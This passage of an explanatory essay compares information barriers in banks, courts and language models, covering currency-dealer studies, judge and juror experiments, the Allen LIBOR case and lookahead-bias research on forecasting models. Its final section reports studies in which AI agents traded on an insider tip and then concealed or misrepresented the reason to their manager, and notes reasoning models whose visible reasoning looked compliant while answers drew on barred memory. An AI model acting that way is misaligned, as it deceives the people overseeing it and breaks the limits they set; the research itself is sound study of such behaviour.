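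The bank can't easily close this route. If its risk managers set limits without using the lenders' news, the bank stays exposed to a risk that some of its staff know about. An AI guardrail that uses knowledge withheld from the agent could leak that knowledge in the same way each time it blocks an action.

### Currency dealers and funds in the same group

Lee and colleagues studied a different barrier, the one between dealers and funds in the same banking group. Many groups own both a dealer, which trades currencies with customers, and funds, which invest customers' money. A dealer that receives a very large order for Israeli shekels learns something about where the exchange rate may go, and a fund in the same group could profit from knowing it. The groups have no such barrier between one fund and another.

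The Bank of Israel collects the names of both sides in nearly every trade involving the shekel. The records cover January 2019 to March 2024 and contain about 20 million trades, 46 banking groups and 7,775 funds, most of them independent. Dealers traded an average of $2.8 billion a day with funds. Over the whole period, they traded a total of $5.51 with funds in their own group.

The researchers identified days on which a dealer or fund made one of its largest 0.1% of trades, reasoning that firms make unusually large trades when they have valuable information. When a dealer made a large trade, they checked whether funds in its group traded more than usual, compared with funds unconnected to the dealer. Public news that moved the shekel would make unconnected funds trade more too, so the comparison would cancel out its effect. The researchers also tested whether dealers responded to large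 trades by funds in their group.

To check that their method could detect a response, the researchers also tested dealers and funds that belonged to different groups but regularly traded with each other, because earlier studies had shown that such firms share information. They excluded pairs that traded with each other on the day of the large trade or during the next five trading days, so that a response couldn't be the other half of the same deal.

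The table shows the results in the December 2024 version of the study. Responses are in standard deviations of a firm's daily trading volume, roughly the size of its typical day-to-day swings. The last column gives the average response over the day of the large trade and the five trading days after it, with a 95% confidence range calculated from the published standard errors.

| Who might respond, and to whose large trade | Barrier? | Response on the day | Six-day average |
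|---|---|---|---|
| Funds, to a dealer in their group | Yes | None detected, at most 0.53 | 0.02 (−0.38 to 0.41) |
| Dealers, to a fund in their group | Yes | None detected, at most 0.08 | 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) |
| Funds, to an outside dealer they often trade with | No | 0.76 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.24) |
| Dealers, to an outside fund they often trade with | No | 0.18 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) |
| Funds, to another fund in their group, no dealer in common | No | 1.80 | 0.24 (0.19 to 0.28) |

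Funds that also shared a dealer with the other fund in their group responded more strongly, by 3.15 standard deviations on the day. The researchers give more weight to the 1.80 estimate, because a shared dealer might have prompted both funds to trade.

Outside trading partners responded on the day of the large trade, but walled-off affiliates, meaning dealers and funds in the same group with a barrier between them, showed no detectable response. The researchers repeated the test with small and medium-sized trades and found no response from anyone, which supports their use of very large trades as a sign of valuable information. The firms also didn't start trading more in the days before the large trade, as they sometimes would have if they and the large trader had been reacting to the same outside source.

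The result for funds is imprecise, partly because most of them rarely traded shekels, with a median of only 18 trades in five years. A response of up to 0.53 standard deviations remains possible, which is about 70% of the response among outside trading partners. The evidence for dealers is stronger, since it excludes anything more than about 45% of the response among outside partners. The six-day averages are weaker evidence for both funds and dealers, because the range for walled-off affiliates includes responses as large as the average for outside partners. The study therefore can't exclude a slower leak of that size.

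Lee and colleagues also looked for hidden leaks in smaller groups of firms and report finding none, but one group is an exception. When both the dealer and the fund did an unusually large share of their trading in swaps, which are agreements to exchange two currencies now and reverse the exchange later, the fund's average response was 1.95 standard deviations. Dealers in this group also responded to funds, by 0.45 standard deviations. Chance would rarely produce either result, although searching through many groups makes a false alarm more likely. The fund figure may also contain a mistake, because its standard error, 0.7148, is identical to the one printed for a different group of firms in another table. The exception deserves a follow-up but isn't enough to overturn the main finding.

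The large responses between funds in the same group suggest what dealers and funds might do without a barrier. The researchers conclude that the barriers are necessary and that they work. But two funds in one group may have the same manager, who buys shekels for both on the same day. This would produce a strong response without anyone passing on a secret. Funds may also lawfully share analysis based on public information. The 1.80 figure could therefore overstate how much a dealer and a fund would share without a barrier.

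### Why the studies disagree

Haselmann and colleagues checked whether banks traded in the right direction, while Lee and colleagues checked whether firms traded more. Suppose a fund planned to sell $4 million of shekels, then received a tip from its group's dealer and bought $4 million instead. The tip changed the fund's decision, so this is a leak, but Lee and colleagues' test would miss it because the fund's volume is the same. If the fund responded to the tip by not trading at all, its volume would fall.

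This is a limitation of the shekel study, but nobody has shown that it caused the study to miss any leaks. Volume did rise in the pairs that had no barrier, so the measure can detect some sharing. It would be least likely to detect trading like that in the German study, where banks built positions from small trades over two weeks. Testing whether affiliated funds bought before the shekel rose and sold before it fell would help settle the question.

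The best-supported explanation is that the results depend on whose money was being traded. The German result came mainly from trades that banks had labelled as own-account. For trades labelled as market making or done for clients, the estimated effects were small and could have been due to chance. Griffin and his co-authors also found little evidence of leaks when they looked at clients and market makers. The funds in the shekel study invest customers' money, and currency dealers do much of their trading to serve customers. American rules also ban most own-account trading by banks with insured deposits, whereas Germany still allows it. The shekel study may therefore have included few of the traders who had most to gain from a leak.

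This explanation is also uncertain. The banks chose the labels themselves, and own-account trading is hard to distinguish from market making, so the German researchers usually combined the two. They also suggest that the result among market makers may be weak because algorithms do most of the market making on Germany's largest exchange, and a lender can't tip off an algorithm in conversation.

The barred knowledge also differed. A lender may know weeks ahead that a particular company will issue a profit warning, and can pass on the useful part in one word. A dealer's knowledge of currency orders goes out of date within about a week, which leaves less time for a leak. This may explain part of the disagreement, but no study has compared the two kinds of knowledge in the same banks. But currency information lasts long enough to be worth sharing, since outside trading partners responded to it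 on the same day. And a 2022 study by Kondor and Pintér suggests that knowledge of customers' orders can cross a barrier. It found that funds earned more when dealers in their group did more business with well-connected clients.

Lee and colleagues suggest that timing could explain the difference. The German records end in 2017, when banks were still adapting to the American reforms that followed the financial crisis. The SEC began a series of cases about weak barriers in 2018, and every banking group in the shekel study does business in the United States, where it has to worry about SEC enforcement. Stricter enforcement could well have reduced leaks, but neither study compares the same banks before and after enforcement tightened. The closest evidence is from Germany, where a law required the largest trading banks to move their own-account trading into separate subsidiaries by July 2016.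 Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the law, but the law changed where banks traded more than how closely regulators watched their barriers.

Risk managers could also account for some of the difference. They have to watch a bank's own share positions because the bank bears the losses. They have less reason to set daily limits for a fund whose customers bear the losses, so this route may not exist in the shekel market. That is conjecture, since the German researchers had no data on limits and the shekel researchers didn't examine risk management. Records showing when a bank changed a trader's limit, and what its lending staff knew at the time, would allow a direct test.

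## Judges, jurors and witnesses told to disregard what they know

A bank can try to keep takeover news from its traders, but a judge often has to hear evidence that the law excludes, because someone must examine disputed evidence to decide whether it is admissible. In a trial without a jury, the same judge then decides the case. Courts therefore rely on people to set aside what they already know. American appeals courts generally presume that trial judges can do this, and in *Samia v. United States* (2023) the Supreme Court still presumed the same of jurors.

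### Experiments with sitting judges

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested 265 sitting judges at five judicial conferences. The judges read short invented cases and ruled on them anonymously. In each case, one group saw only the admissible evidence, and another saw the same evidence plus a fact they were supposed to disregard. This is close to the leak test described earlier, and researchers can run the same comparison on a language model. The comparison can reveal a leak across a group of judges, but not in any one judge's ruling.

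In one case, a delivery company's truck had hit a schoolteacher, who lost his right arm. The company admitted fault, so the judge only had to set the damages. The judge had also presided over failed settlement talks. Some judges read that the teacher's lawyer had demanded $10 million during those talks, while others read only that he wanted a significant payment. They also read a reminder that settlement discussions are not admissible at trial. Judges who knew about the $10 million demand still awarded nearly three times as much on average as those who didn't. In another version, a demand for $175,000 cut the average award by more than half.

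These averages overstate the change in a typical ruling because some judges made very large awards. The median award rose from $700,000 to $1 million with the high demand and fell from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low one.

The table shows the results for all seven kinds of barred fact, with the number of judges in brackets. Where judges had to rule on whether to admit the fact, the last column covers only those who excluded it.

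| Barred fact | What the table measures | Judges who didn't know it | Judges who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Average award | $1,396,000 (47) | $612,000 (53) |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Average award | $808,000 (37) | $2,210,000 (38) |
| A client's admission to his lawyer | Rulings for the client | 56% (45) | 29% (24) |
| A complainant's sexual history | Convictions for sexual assault | 49% (55) | 20% (35) |
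| An injured man's old fraud convictions | Average award | $778,000 (43) | $685,000 (61), weak evidence |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months (12) | 86 months (13) |
| What a police search found | Rulings that the police had good enough grounds to search | 24% (46) | 28% (47) |
| A confession after police ignored requests for a lawyer | Convictions for robbery | 18% (51) | 21% (53) |

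The client in the third row was a consultant who claimed that a film studio had promised him, over breakfast, a producer's credit. To decide whether a tape of him talking to his lawyer was privileged, the judges had to listen to it. On the tape, he said he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Judges who ruled that the tape was privileged found for him about half as often as judges who had never heard it. Some wrote on the questionnaire that they would step aside in a real case.

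The comparison leaves out the third of the judges who heard the tape and admitted it. If those judges were already unusually sympathetic to the consultant, leaving them out would exaggerate the effect. The settlement experiment is cleaner evidence because the researchers decided which judges learned of the demand, and no judge had to rule on whether to admit it.

### Two facts that judges seemed to ignore

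A robbery suspect asked twice for a lawyer, but the police kept questioning him. Two hours later he wrote a confession that included a detail they hadn't told him, that the robber had dropped his mask and gun outside the shop. Of the 54 judges who read about this, 53 excluded the confession. These judges convicted him on the remaining evidence about as often as judges who didn't know he had confessed.

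In the search case, a police officer thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine through a car's open window. One group of judges decided whether to give him a warrant to search the boot. The other group learned that he had already searched it and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, and decided whether his grounds before the search were good enough. The two groups gave nearly the same answer. This surprised the researchers, because people who know an outcome nearly always overestimate how predictable it was.

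Both experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect. Each had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, about the size of the effect in the tape and sexual history cases, but only a 20% to 26% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. Wistrich and colleagues also suggest that the judges in the confession case may have been influenced by the confession and then compensated by demanding stronger proof. On average, their verdicts would then look the same as if they had ignored it.

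Both exceptions involved constitutional rights, but the researchers doubt that this explains them, because they see no reason for judges to take the privacy of legal advice less seriously. They tentatively suggest that the prospect of an appeal matters more. Defendants often appeal against convictions and rulings on searches, and a higher court may overturn them. Higher courts rarely change damages awards, and prosecutors can't appeal against an acquittal. A judge who expects another court to review a decision has more reason to make sure it is justified without the barred fact. This explanation fits all seven cases, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and none of the judges faced a real appeal.

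### Jurors and the reason for disregarding evidence

Psychologists have tested mock jurors far more often than judges, with mixed results. In 1997, Kassin and Sommers gave students a summary of a murder case with weak evidence. When the summary left out a recorded phone call in which the defendant incriminated himself, 24% of the students voted to convict. When it included the call as admissible evidence, 79% did. A third group read that the judge had told them to disregard the call because the police had recorded it illegally, and 55% voted to convict. A fourth group read that they should disregard it because the recording was inaudible, and 24% voted to convict, the same share as in the group that never read about the call.

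Golding and Hauselt found a similar pattern outside the courtroom in 1994. They asked students to rate how nice a teaching assistant was on a scale from one to ten. The average was 9.33 among students who had heard nothing bad about her and 6.58 among those who had. When the person who told them added that she probably shouldn't have mentioned it, the average was only 6.71. When she said instead that she had been thinking of someone else, it was 8.09.

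People in these experiments were much better at disregarding information they had reason to think was wrong than information that was merely off limits. But a juror who discounts an inaudible tape isn't setting aside knowledge, because he can't learn anything from it. The illegal recording is a closer parallel to a bank's takeover news, which is true and useful. Telling jurors to disregard that recording removed less than half of its effect.

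In 2006, Steblay and colleagues combined the results of more than 40 studies of mock jurors. According to Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, which quotes their conclusions, barred evidence still had a small but "quite robust" effect on verdicts after jurors were told to disregard it. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally. Giving a reason may therefore help, but probably only if it gives jurors grounds to doubt the evidence. Even that is uncertain, since a 1995 experiment by Pickel found that a legal explanation made jurors less likely to comply.

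Telling jurors to ignore a fact can also increase its influence. In a study from the 1950s, mock juries awarded an injured passenger an average of $33,000 when they heard that the driver had no insurance and $37,000 when they heard that he did. Juries that heard about the insurance and were then told by the judge to ignore it awarded $46,000. The study used only thirty juries, and later experiments have found the effect only in some cases. Some have found the opposite, where jurors are so anxious to ignore a fact that they favour the side it would have hurt. This overcorrection is also a leak in the sense used here, because the verdict still depends on the barred fact.

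Psychologists have several explanations for why people find it hard to disregard a fact. People may resent being told what to think, or may decide that convicting a guilty defendant matters more than a rule of evidence. Suppressing a thought also requires checking that it hasn't come back, which brings it to mind. When Wegner and colleagues told students not to think of a white bear, they reported thinking of one more than once a minute. The most troublesome explanation for a court is that a fact changes how people interpret what they hear next. A juror who knows about a confession may find an unreliable eyewitness more convincing, and can then sincerely say that the eyewitness, not the confession, persuaded them.

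Courts make exceptions to their presumption that jurors follow instructions. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that an instruction was not enough when jurors at a joint trial had heard one defendant's confession accusing the other. The Court saw too great a risk that jurors would use the confession against the other defendant, and too much harm if they did.

### Testimony that the government has forced

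US law is stricter when the government has compelled someone to speak. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing people to testify against themselves in a criminal case, so a witness can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him. The government can override the refusal by promising not to use the answers against him, but it must be clear how much the promise covers.

*Nonevidentiary Use of Compelled Testimony and the Increased Likelihood of Conviction* (Keenan, 1990) describes Congress's successive attempts to protect witnesses who are compelled to testify. In 1857 Congress promised witnesses who appeared before it that nobody would prosecute them for anything they revealed. Witnesses soon began volunteering crimes to escape punishment for them, so Congress narrowed the promise to cover only the testimony itself. In 1892, in a case about a grain shipper named Counselman,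 the Supreme Court held that a similar promise was too narrow. If a witness has to reveal where he keeps his secret accounts, a ban on quoting him in court gives him little protection, because prosecutors can still go and get the accounts.

Congress went back to full protection from prosecution, and in 1970 it adopted a compromise. Prosecutors could still charge the witness, but they could not use his testimony or anything derived from it. Lawyers use the term "derivative use" for using barred information indirectly, through the evidence or choices it helped to shape.

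Two witnesses who refused to testify under the new law argued that it could not protect them, because nobody could trace all the subtle ways their answers might help a prosecutor. Justice Powell's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) upheld the law and placed the burden of proof on the prosecution. If prosecutors later charge the witness, they have to prove that their evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of the compelled testimony. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Derivative Use Immunity*, a page from an archived manual for prosecutors, quotes the Court's warning that they must do more than rebut a suspicion of taint. A prosecutor who wants to use the secret accounts has to show how investigators found them, for example by producing a search warrant obtained before the witness testified.

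Courts treat prosecutors in nearly the opposite way from jurors. They presume that a juror has disregarded a barred fact, but under *Kastigar* they require a prosecutor to prove that the evidence was not derived from one, even indirectly. The difference matters most when nobody can tell whether the barred information was used. In the Morgan Stanley case, the SEC made no finding that a leak had caused the traders' short sales. Under *Kastigar*, that uncertainty would count against the side that had the information.

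### The witness in the LIBOR case

*United States v. Allen* (2017), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, shows how demanding this proof can be. The case concerned LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on banks' daily estimates of their own borrowing costs. Prosecutors accused Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, former employees of the Dutch bank Rabobank in London, of adjusting the bank's estimates to help its traders.

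Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, interviewed both men in 2013. They could have gone to prison for refusing to answer. British law protected them from direct use of their answers, but not from use of evidence derived from them. American prosecutors were investigating at the same time and knew that the compelled interviews could ruin their case, so they and the British regulator agreed to keep their investigations separate. The Americans interviewed each witness before the British did, so that nothing from the British interview could influence the American one.

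The testimony reached the American case through another Rabobank employee, Paul Robson, who submitted the bank's estimates for the Japanese yen. He told the British regulator in January 2013 that nobody at the bank had done anything improper. Later that year the regulator opened a case against him and, following its normal procedure, sent him the evidence, including transcripts of Allen's and Conti's interviews. Robson studied the transcripts over two or three days, underlined passages and took about five pages of notes. The regulator then dropped its case, and American prosecutors charged him. He pleaded guilty and agreed to help them.

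Robson now gave a very different account. He was the only witness who said that Allen had instructed staff to adjust the estimates. An FBI agent relayed Robson's account to the grand jury that indicted Allen and Conti, and Robson testified at their trial in 2015. The jury convicted them, and the judge sentenced Allen to two years in prison and Conti to a year and a day.

After the trial, the judge held a hearing on whether the transcripts had influenced Robson. He decided they hadn't, because Robson's own experience at the bank was an independent source for his evidence. The Second Circuit disagreed. It held that when a witness has had substantial exposure to compelled testimony, the prosecution must prove at a minimum that reading the testimony "did not shape, alter, or affect" the evidence the prosecution used. The best proof is a record of what the witness said before reading the testimony,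 which lawyers call canned testimony. If the witness's later account matches that record, it can't have come from the compelled testimony.

Prosecutors had such a record of Robson's earlier account, but it contradicted what he said at trial. He had told the regulator, for example, that he didn't really know how the bank structured its bonuses. He later circled passages about bonuses in Allen's transcript, and at trial he described the system much as Allen had. By the government's count, Allen's compelled testimony touched on 27 of the 58 topics Robson covered at trial, and Conti's on 18.

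In response, prosecutors relied on Robson's denial. He said that the transcripts had not informed his testimony in any way and that he had learned no new facts from them, but then admitted that he had read about conversations he hadn't known of. The court held that a general denial could not be enough when a witness had changed his story so much after reading the testimony. It overturned the convictions. It also dismissed the charges, because it could not be sure that the grand jury would have brought them without Robson.

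The prosecution lost because it couldn't show whether the transcripts had changed Robson's story, not because the court found that they had. He had good reason to deny wrongdoing in 2013, when he was under investigation, and he may have started telling the truth once he had pleaded guilty. The rule will sometimes exclude honest evidence, but a rule that accepted Robson's word about the transcripts would have relied on him to know how two days with them had affected his memory. The experiments on judges and jurors give little reason to trust anyone's judgement about that.

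The separation between the two agencies applied only to investigators, so it did not keep the transcripts from Robson, a witness. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb told clients that it was hard to see how American prosecutors could have prevented this, since British procedure entitled Robson to see the evidence against him. The court, however, said that the government bore the risk of poor coordination.

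### Uses that produce no evidence

A prosecutor can also benefit from compelled testimony even if none of her evidence comes from it. Suppose she reads in the testimony that a suspect plans to blame his manager. She might charge the manager first, or prepare questions that undermine the excuse, using only documents she already had. Every exhibit would have an independent source, but the suspect would still be worse off for having been forced to talk.

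Federal appeals courts disagree about whether *Kastigar* forbids indirect uses of compelled testimony. The Eighth Circuit took a strict view in *United States v. McDaniel* (1973), which some read as barring a prosecution whenever the testimony might have influenced the prosecutor's thinking. In *United States v. Mariani* (1988), the Second Circuit refused to block a case merely because compelled testimony might have "tangentially influenced" how a prosecutor thought about the charges or prepared for trial. In *Allen*, it also left open whether prosecutors must rule out subtler effects on a witness, such as refreshing his memory. The D.C. Circuit had already held that they must, in cases arising from the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s.

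Keenan took a position between these. In his view, the law forbids any use of compelled testimony that makes a conviction more likely, even if that use produces no evidence. He disagreed with critics of strict rules, who generally assume that prosecutors could never prove they had complied, and that forcing someone to testify would therefore in effect protect him from prosecution altogether. Keenan thought procedural safeguards could solve this practical problem.

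Keenan's position is right by the leak test. The barred knowledge has affected the prosecutor's decisions if she would have charged someone else or asked different questions had the suspect's testimony been different. The *Mariani* approach allows some of these leaks because they are so hard to detect. A court can check an exhibit's history, but there is rarely any record of the questions a prosecutor would have asked if she hadn't read the testimony.

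A separate prosecution team avoids the need for such a record. One group of lawyers can handle the compelled testimony while another, which never sees it, decides on charges and tries the case. The prosecution team still has to show that none of the testimony reached it through colleagues or, as in *Allen*, through a witness. But it can show much of this with records of who had access to the testimony and when, which are easier to check than a lawyer's account of her own thinking.

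Wistrich and colleagues similarly proposed that a judge who supervises settlement talks should not go on to decide the same case without a jury. They suggested assigning two judges to each case, one to decide it and one to handle everything else. Some federal courts already divide the work roughly this way. This takes more work because two judges have to learn the same case, but the judge who sets the damages never hears the $10 million demand.

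## Language models told to ignore knowledge, or trained without it

Training a new language model on text that omits the barred fact is the closest equivalent to bringing in a second judge. This is expensive, so people more often tell an existing model to ignore the fact.

Researchers can test a model's forecasting quickly only on events whose outcomes are already known, but the model's training data probably includes those outcomes. A model trained in 2025 that "predicts" the 2024 American presidential election may simply be repeating the result from its training data, a problem economists call lookahead bias. Waiting for new events avoids the problem but can take years. Some researchers have therefore used simulated ignorance, which means instructing a model to answer as if it lacked knowledge that it has, usually by telling it to ignore everything after a certain date.

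### Forecasting with the answers in memory

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The models answered 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. All the answers became known after that date. For 201 questions, the answer became known before any model's training data ended, so every model had probably seen it. For the other 276, the answer became known after every model's training data ended. If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both sets.

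Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gives to "yes" and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on the older questions and about 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of the gap, leaving about 0.07 points. Mock jurors told to disregard an illegal recording did about as well.

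The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that elections and wars receive so much coverage that a model's memory of them is harder to suppress than its memory of a company's quarterly figures. If they are right, the instruction works least well on the best-known facts.

Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they leaked more than the other six. When the researchers asked for written reasoning, the remaining gap was 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others. But 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations did not refer to anything after the cutoff, compared with 98.2% of the others' explanations. That difference is tiny, but someone relying on the explanations would have concluded that the other six leaked more.

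Li and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards a model both for following instructions in its visible reasoning and for reaching the right answer. The model may learn to write reasoning that follows the instructions but still ends with the recalled answer. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the reasoning models may instead just recall more.

Two of their examples show how hard it can be to tell from a single answer whether a model used knowledge it was told to ignore. One question asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash said 100% and mentioned that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified, which plainly broke the instruction. Another asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. A Gemini model noted that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10% to 20% as a starting point and answered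 4%. Memory may have lowered the number, but a careful forecaster who knew nothing about 2023 could have given the same answer.

### Whether the newer questions were just harder

The gap would mean much less if the newer questions were harder for everyone. Li and colleagues checked this using forecasts people made on Metaculus in the first two weeks after each question opened. People scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011, which is about a sixth of the gap that remained after the instruction.

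But even a model that perfectly followed the instruction to pretend it was January 2023 might do worse on the newer set, because it would have to look much further ahead to answer a question about 2025 than one about 2023. The human scores don't rule this out, because people on Metaculus answered each question when it opened and so did not have this handicap.

A comparison between two models deals with this objection. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's in January 2025, so only DeepSeek's could have included the answers to questions that closed in the last three months of 2024. On those questions, with both models given the same pretended date, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose answers couldn't have been in either model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23, so general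 ability doesn't explain DeepSeek's lead.

Each model's scores also worsened sharply at the end of its own training data, and these cutoffs fell on two different dates. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty may explain a little of the gap, but memory is a much better explanation for most of it.

### The same numbers with a different date

*Fake Date Tests*, by Bank of Russia economists Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), came closer to the leak test by changing only dates in the prompt. In one version, the economists gave a model the American interest rate, growth and inflation figures for May 2005 and asked it to forecast the interest rate a year later, using no other knowledge from after May 2002. In the other version, they kept the figures and the instruction the same but told the model that the date was February 2030.

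The model may use the figures but nothing else it knows about the years after 2002. That knowledge is useful if the date is 2005 but of little use if the date is an imaginary 2030. A model that followed the instruction should therefore produce the same spread of forecasts in both versions.

The researchers repeated the test for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. They used Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, three open-weight models, which anyone can download. All three failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth. The forecasts differed most around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

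The figures for November 2008 showed weak growth, fairly high inflation and an interest rate of 1%. When the prompt gave the real date, all three models treated these as signs of a recession and made lower forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified this by citing the low interest rate, but when the prompt gave the same rate with a 2030 date, it put more emphasis on the risk of inflation. The 2008 explanations sounded sensible, so nobody could have spotted the problem from them alone.

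One weakness of the test is that a model might respond to the year 2030 for reasons unrelated to memory, perhaps because the year appears in so many long-range plans. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by varying the date between 2025 and 2035, a period no model had anything to remember about. The forecasts usually changed much less than in the main test, but for Qwen3 with recent figures they sometimes changed about as much. Such effects cast doubt on a few results but can't explain the large differences around 2008.

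The leaked knowledge was not always about the future. The researchers read samples of the explanations and found few references to events after the forecast date. Many of the models seem to have used the barred information that a crisis was under way in November 2008, but not necessarily information about how it ended.

### Stored knowledge and used knowledge

A model may remember an outcome without that memory affecting its forecast. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured memory and its effect on forecasts separately. To measure memory, they gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, with no news, and asked it to answer "up", "down" or "unknown" for how the shares had moved that day. Their measure is the total probability the model gives to "up" and "down", which is near one when the model is very likely to pick a direction and near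 zero when it is very unlikely to.

In July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. When the researchers asked about that day, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. For dates in 2024, after the model's training data ended, the measure was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries.

To test whether memory affected forecasts, the researchers had the model rate 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the company's shares. Each step up in the rating went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher where the memory measure was zero, and 0.30 points higher where it was one. The researchers had not told the model either to ignore its memory or to use it. The ratings also predicted returns in 2024, which the model could not have memorized, so it had some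 skill at reading headlines.

A simplified version of their equation shows how memory and its use combine. Suppose that even the best honest forecast misses the outcome by a surprise, e. Let m be how much of the outcome the model has memorised, and u how much of that memory enters its forecasts, both on a scale from zero to one. Then

forecast = honest forecast + u × m × e.

This forecast misses by (1 − um)e, so its average squared error is (1 − um)² times that of the honest forecast. If m is 0.8 and u is 0.1, it falls by about 15%. If u is zero, it doesn't fall, however much the model remembers.

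In other cases the benefit may exist but be too small to measure. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) studied models that read statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve. They first named a calendar quarter and asked the models whether the American economy had grown at an annual rate above 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them clearly beat a set of models that could not have known the outcomes.

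The researchers then added each model's reading of the documents to a statistical forecast of the current quarter's growth. They compared eight models that could have known the outcomes with the set that could not. The forecast errors with the eight models ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower. But the test covered only 50 quarters and could reliably detect only a reduction of at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on the model. It could easily have missed a reduction of several per cent, so it is weak evidence that memory is harmless.

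The models' recall may also have been too imprecise to help. They could identify which years had been strong, but there was too little data to show whether they could recall individual quarters, which the forecast required.

More information does not always help a model, and it can make forecasts worse. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), six trading agents earned as much without news headlines as with them. One likely reason is that faster traders had already acted on the news. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Glasserman and Lin, in which trades based on GPT's reading of headlines did better when the researchers removed the company names, apparently because the model's knowledge of the companies interfered with its reading more than it helped.

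But a leak can change a decision without improving it, so a test that measures only profits or accuracy could miss one. The fake-date test is better in this respect because it compares the forecasts with each other, regardless of which was right.

### An insider tip in the prompt

The experiments above concern knowledge that models gained in training. A bank trader is more likely to learn a secret from a colleague, and researchers can imitate this by putting a tip in the prompt. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to perform. It received a tip about a merger, traded on it and then hid the reason for the trade from its own manager.

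Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran this scenario on seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The public recommendation was to hold the shares, and a private message revealed an imminent merger. No prompt told the models to use the tip or to conceal it. The researchers ran each model 100 times on every combination of four sets of general instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure.

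Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. In about nine out of ten of these runs, the agent hid or misrepresented the tip's role when reporting to its manager. Nearly all of these agents continued to do so when the manager asked them directly.

Teams did worse, trading on the tip in 68.2% of runs when the researchers divided the job among three agents, one to gather information, one to recommend a strategy and one to decide. They did so in 95.6% of runs when the organisation's survival was under threat. Ethical instructions generally reduced such trades but gave little protection under that threat. Teams given these instructions still traded on the tip, concealed the reason and stuck to their story in 80% of runs.

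Training the models to be honest worked better than instructing them. The researchers trained them on general examples of honest disclosure that didn't mention insider trading. Afterwards, single agents still traded on the tip in 24% of runs, down from 35%, and teams in 37%, down from 68%. In a further stage, a smaller honest model corrected a larger model's answers. After that stage, single agents sustained their concealment in 6% of runs, compared with 31% before any of this training, and teams in 15%, compared with 62%.

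These rates are a poor guide to the strongest current models. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. The results also depend on the scenario. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a critique of the original experiment, notes that changing the general instructions greatly altered how often GPT-4 made the trade. The AI company Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own simulated tests, and adds that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in one.

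Another objection in the critique is that GPT-4 may only have been continuing a story about a dishonest trader, which would not show that it intended to deceive. That is a reasonable objection to calling the model a schemer, but an information barrier has failed if the model would not have bought the shares without the tip, whatever its motive.

### Models that never saw the answer

A model can't recall an answer that was never in its training text. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models whose training text stops at cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They gave each version a list of American presidents and asked for the next name. No version correctly named a president elected after its cutoff. But the models also got 16 of 83 answers wrong for elections before their cutoffs, so a failure to name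 a president doesn't prove that the name was missing from the training text.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a program collected them. A page collected in 2015 might be much older, but it can't contain news from 2016. They also measured how well each model predicted the wording of news headlines from different years. In the examples they show, the predictions became steadily worse after the model's cutoff, as expected if the model had not seen later text.

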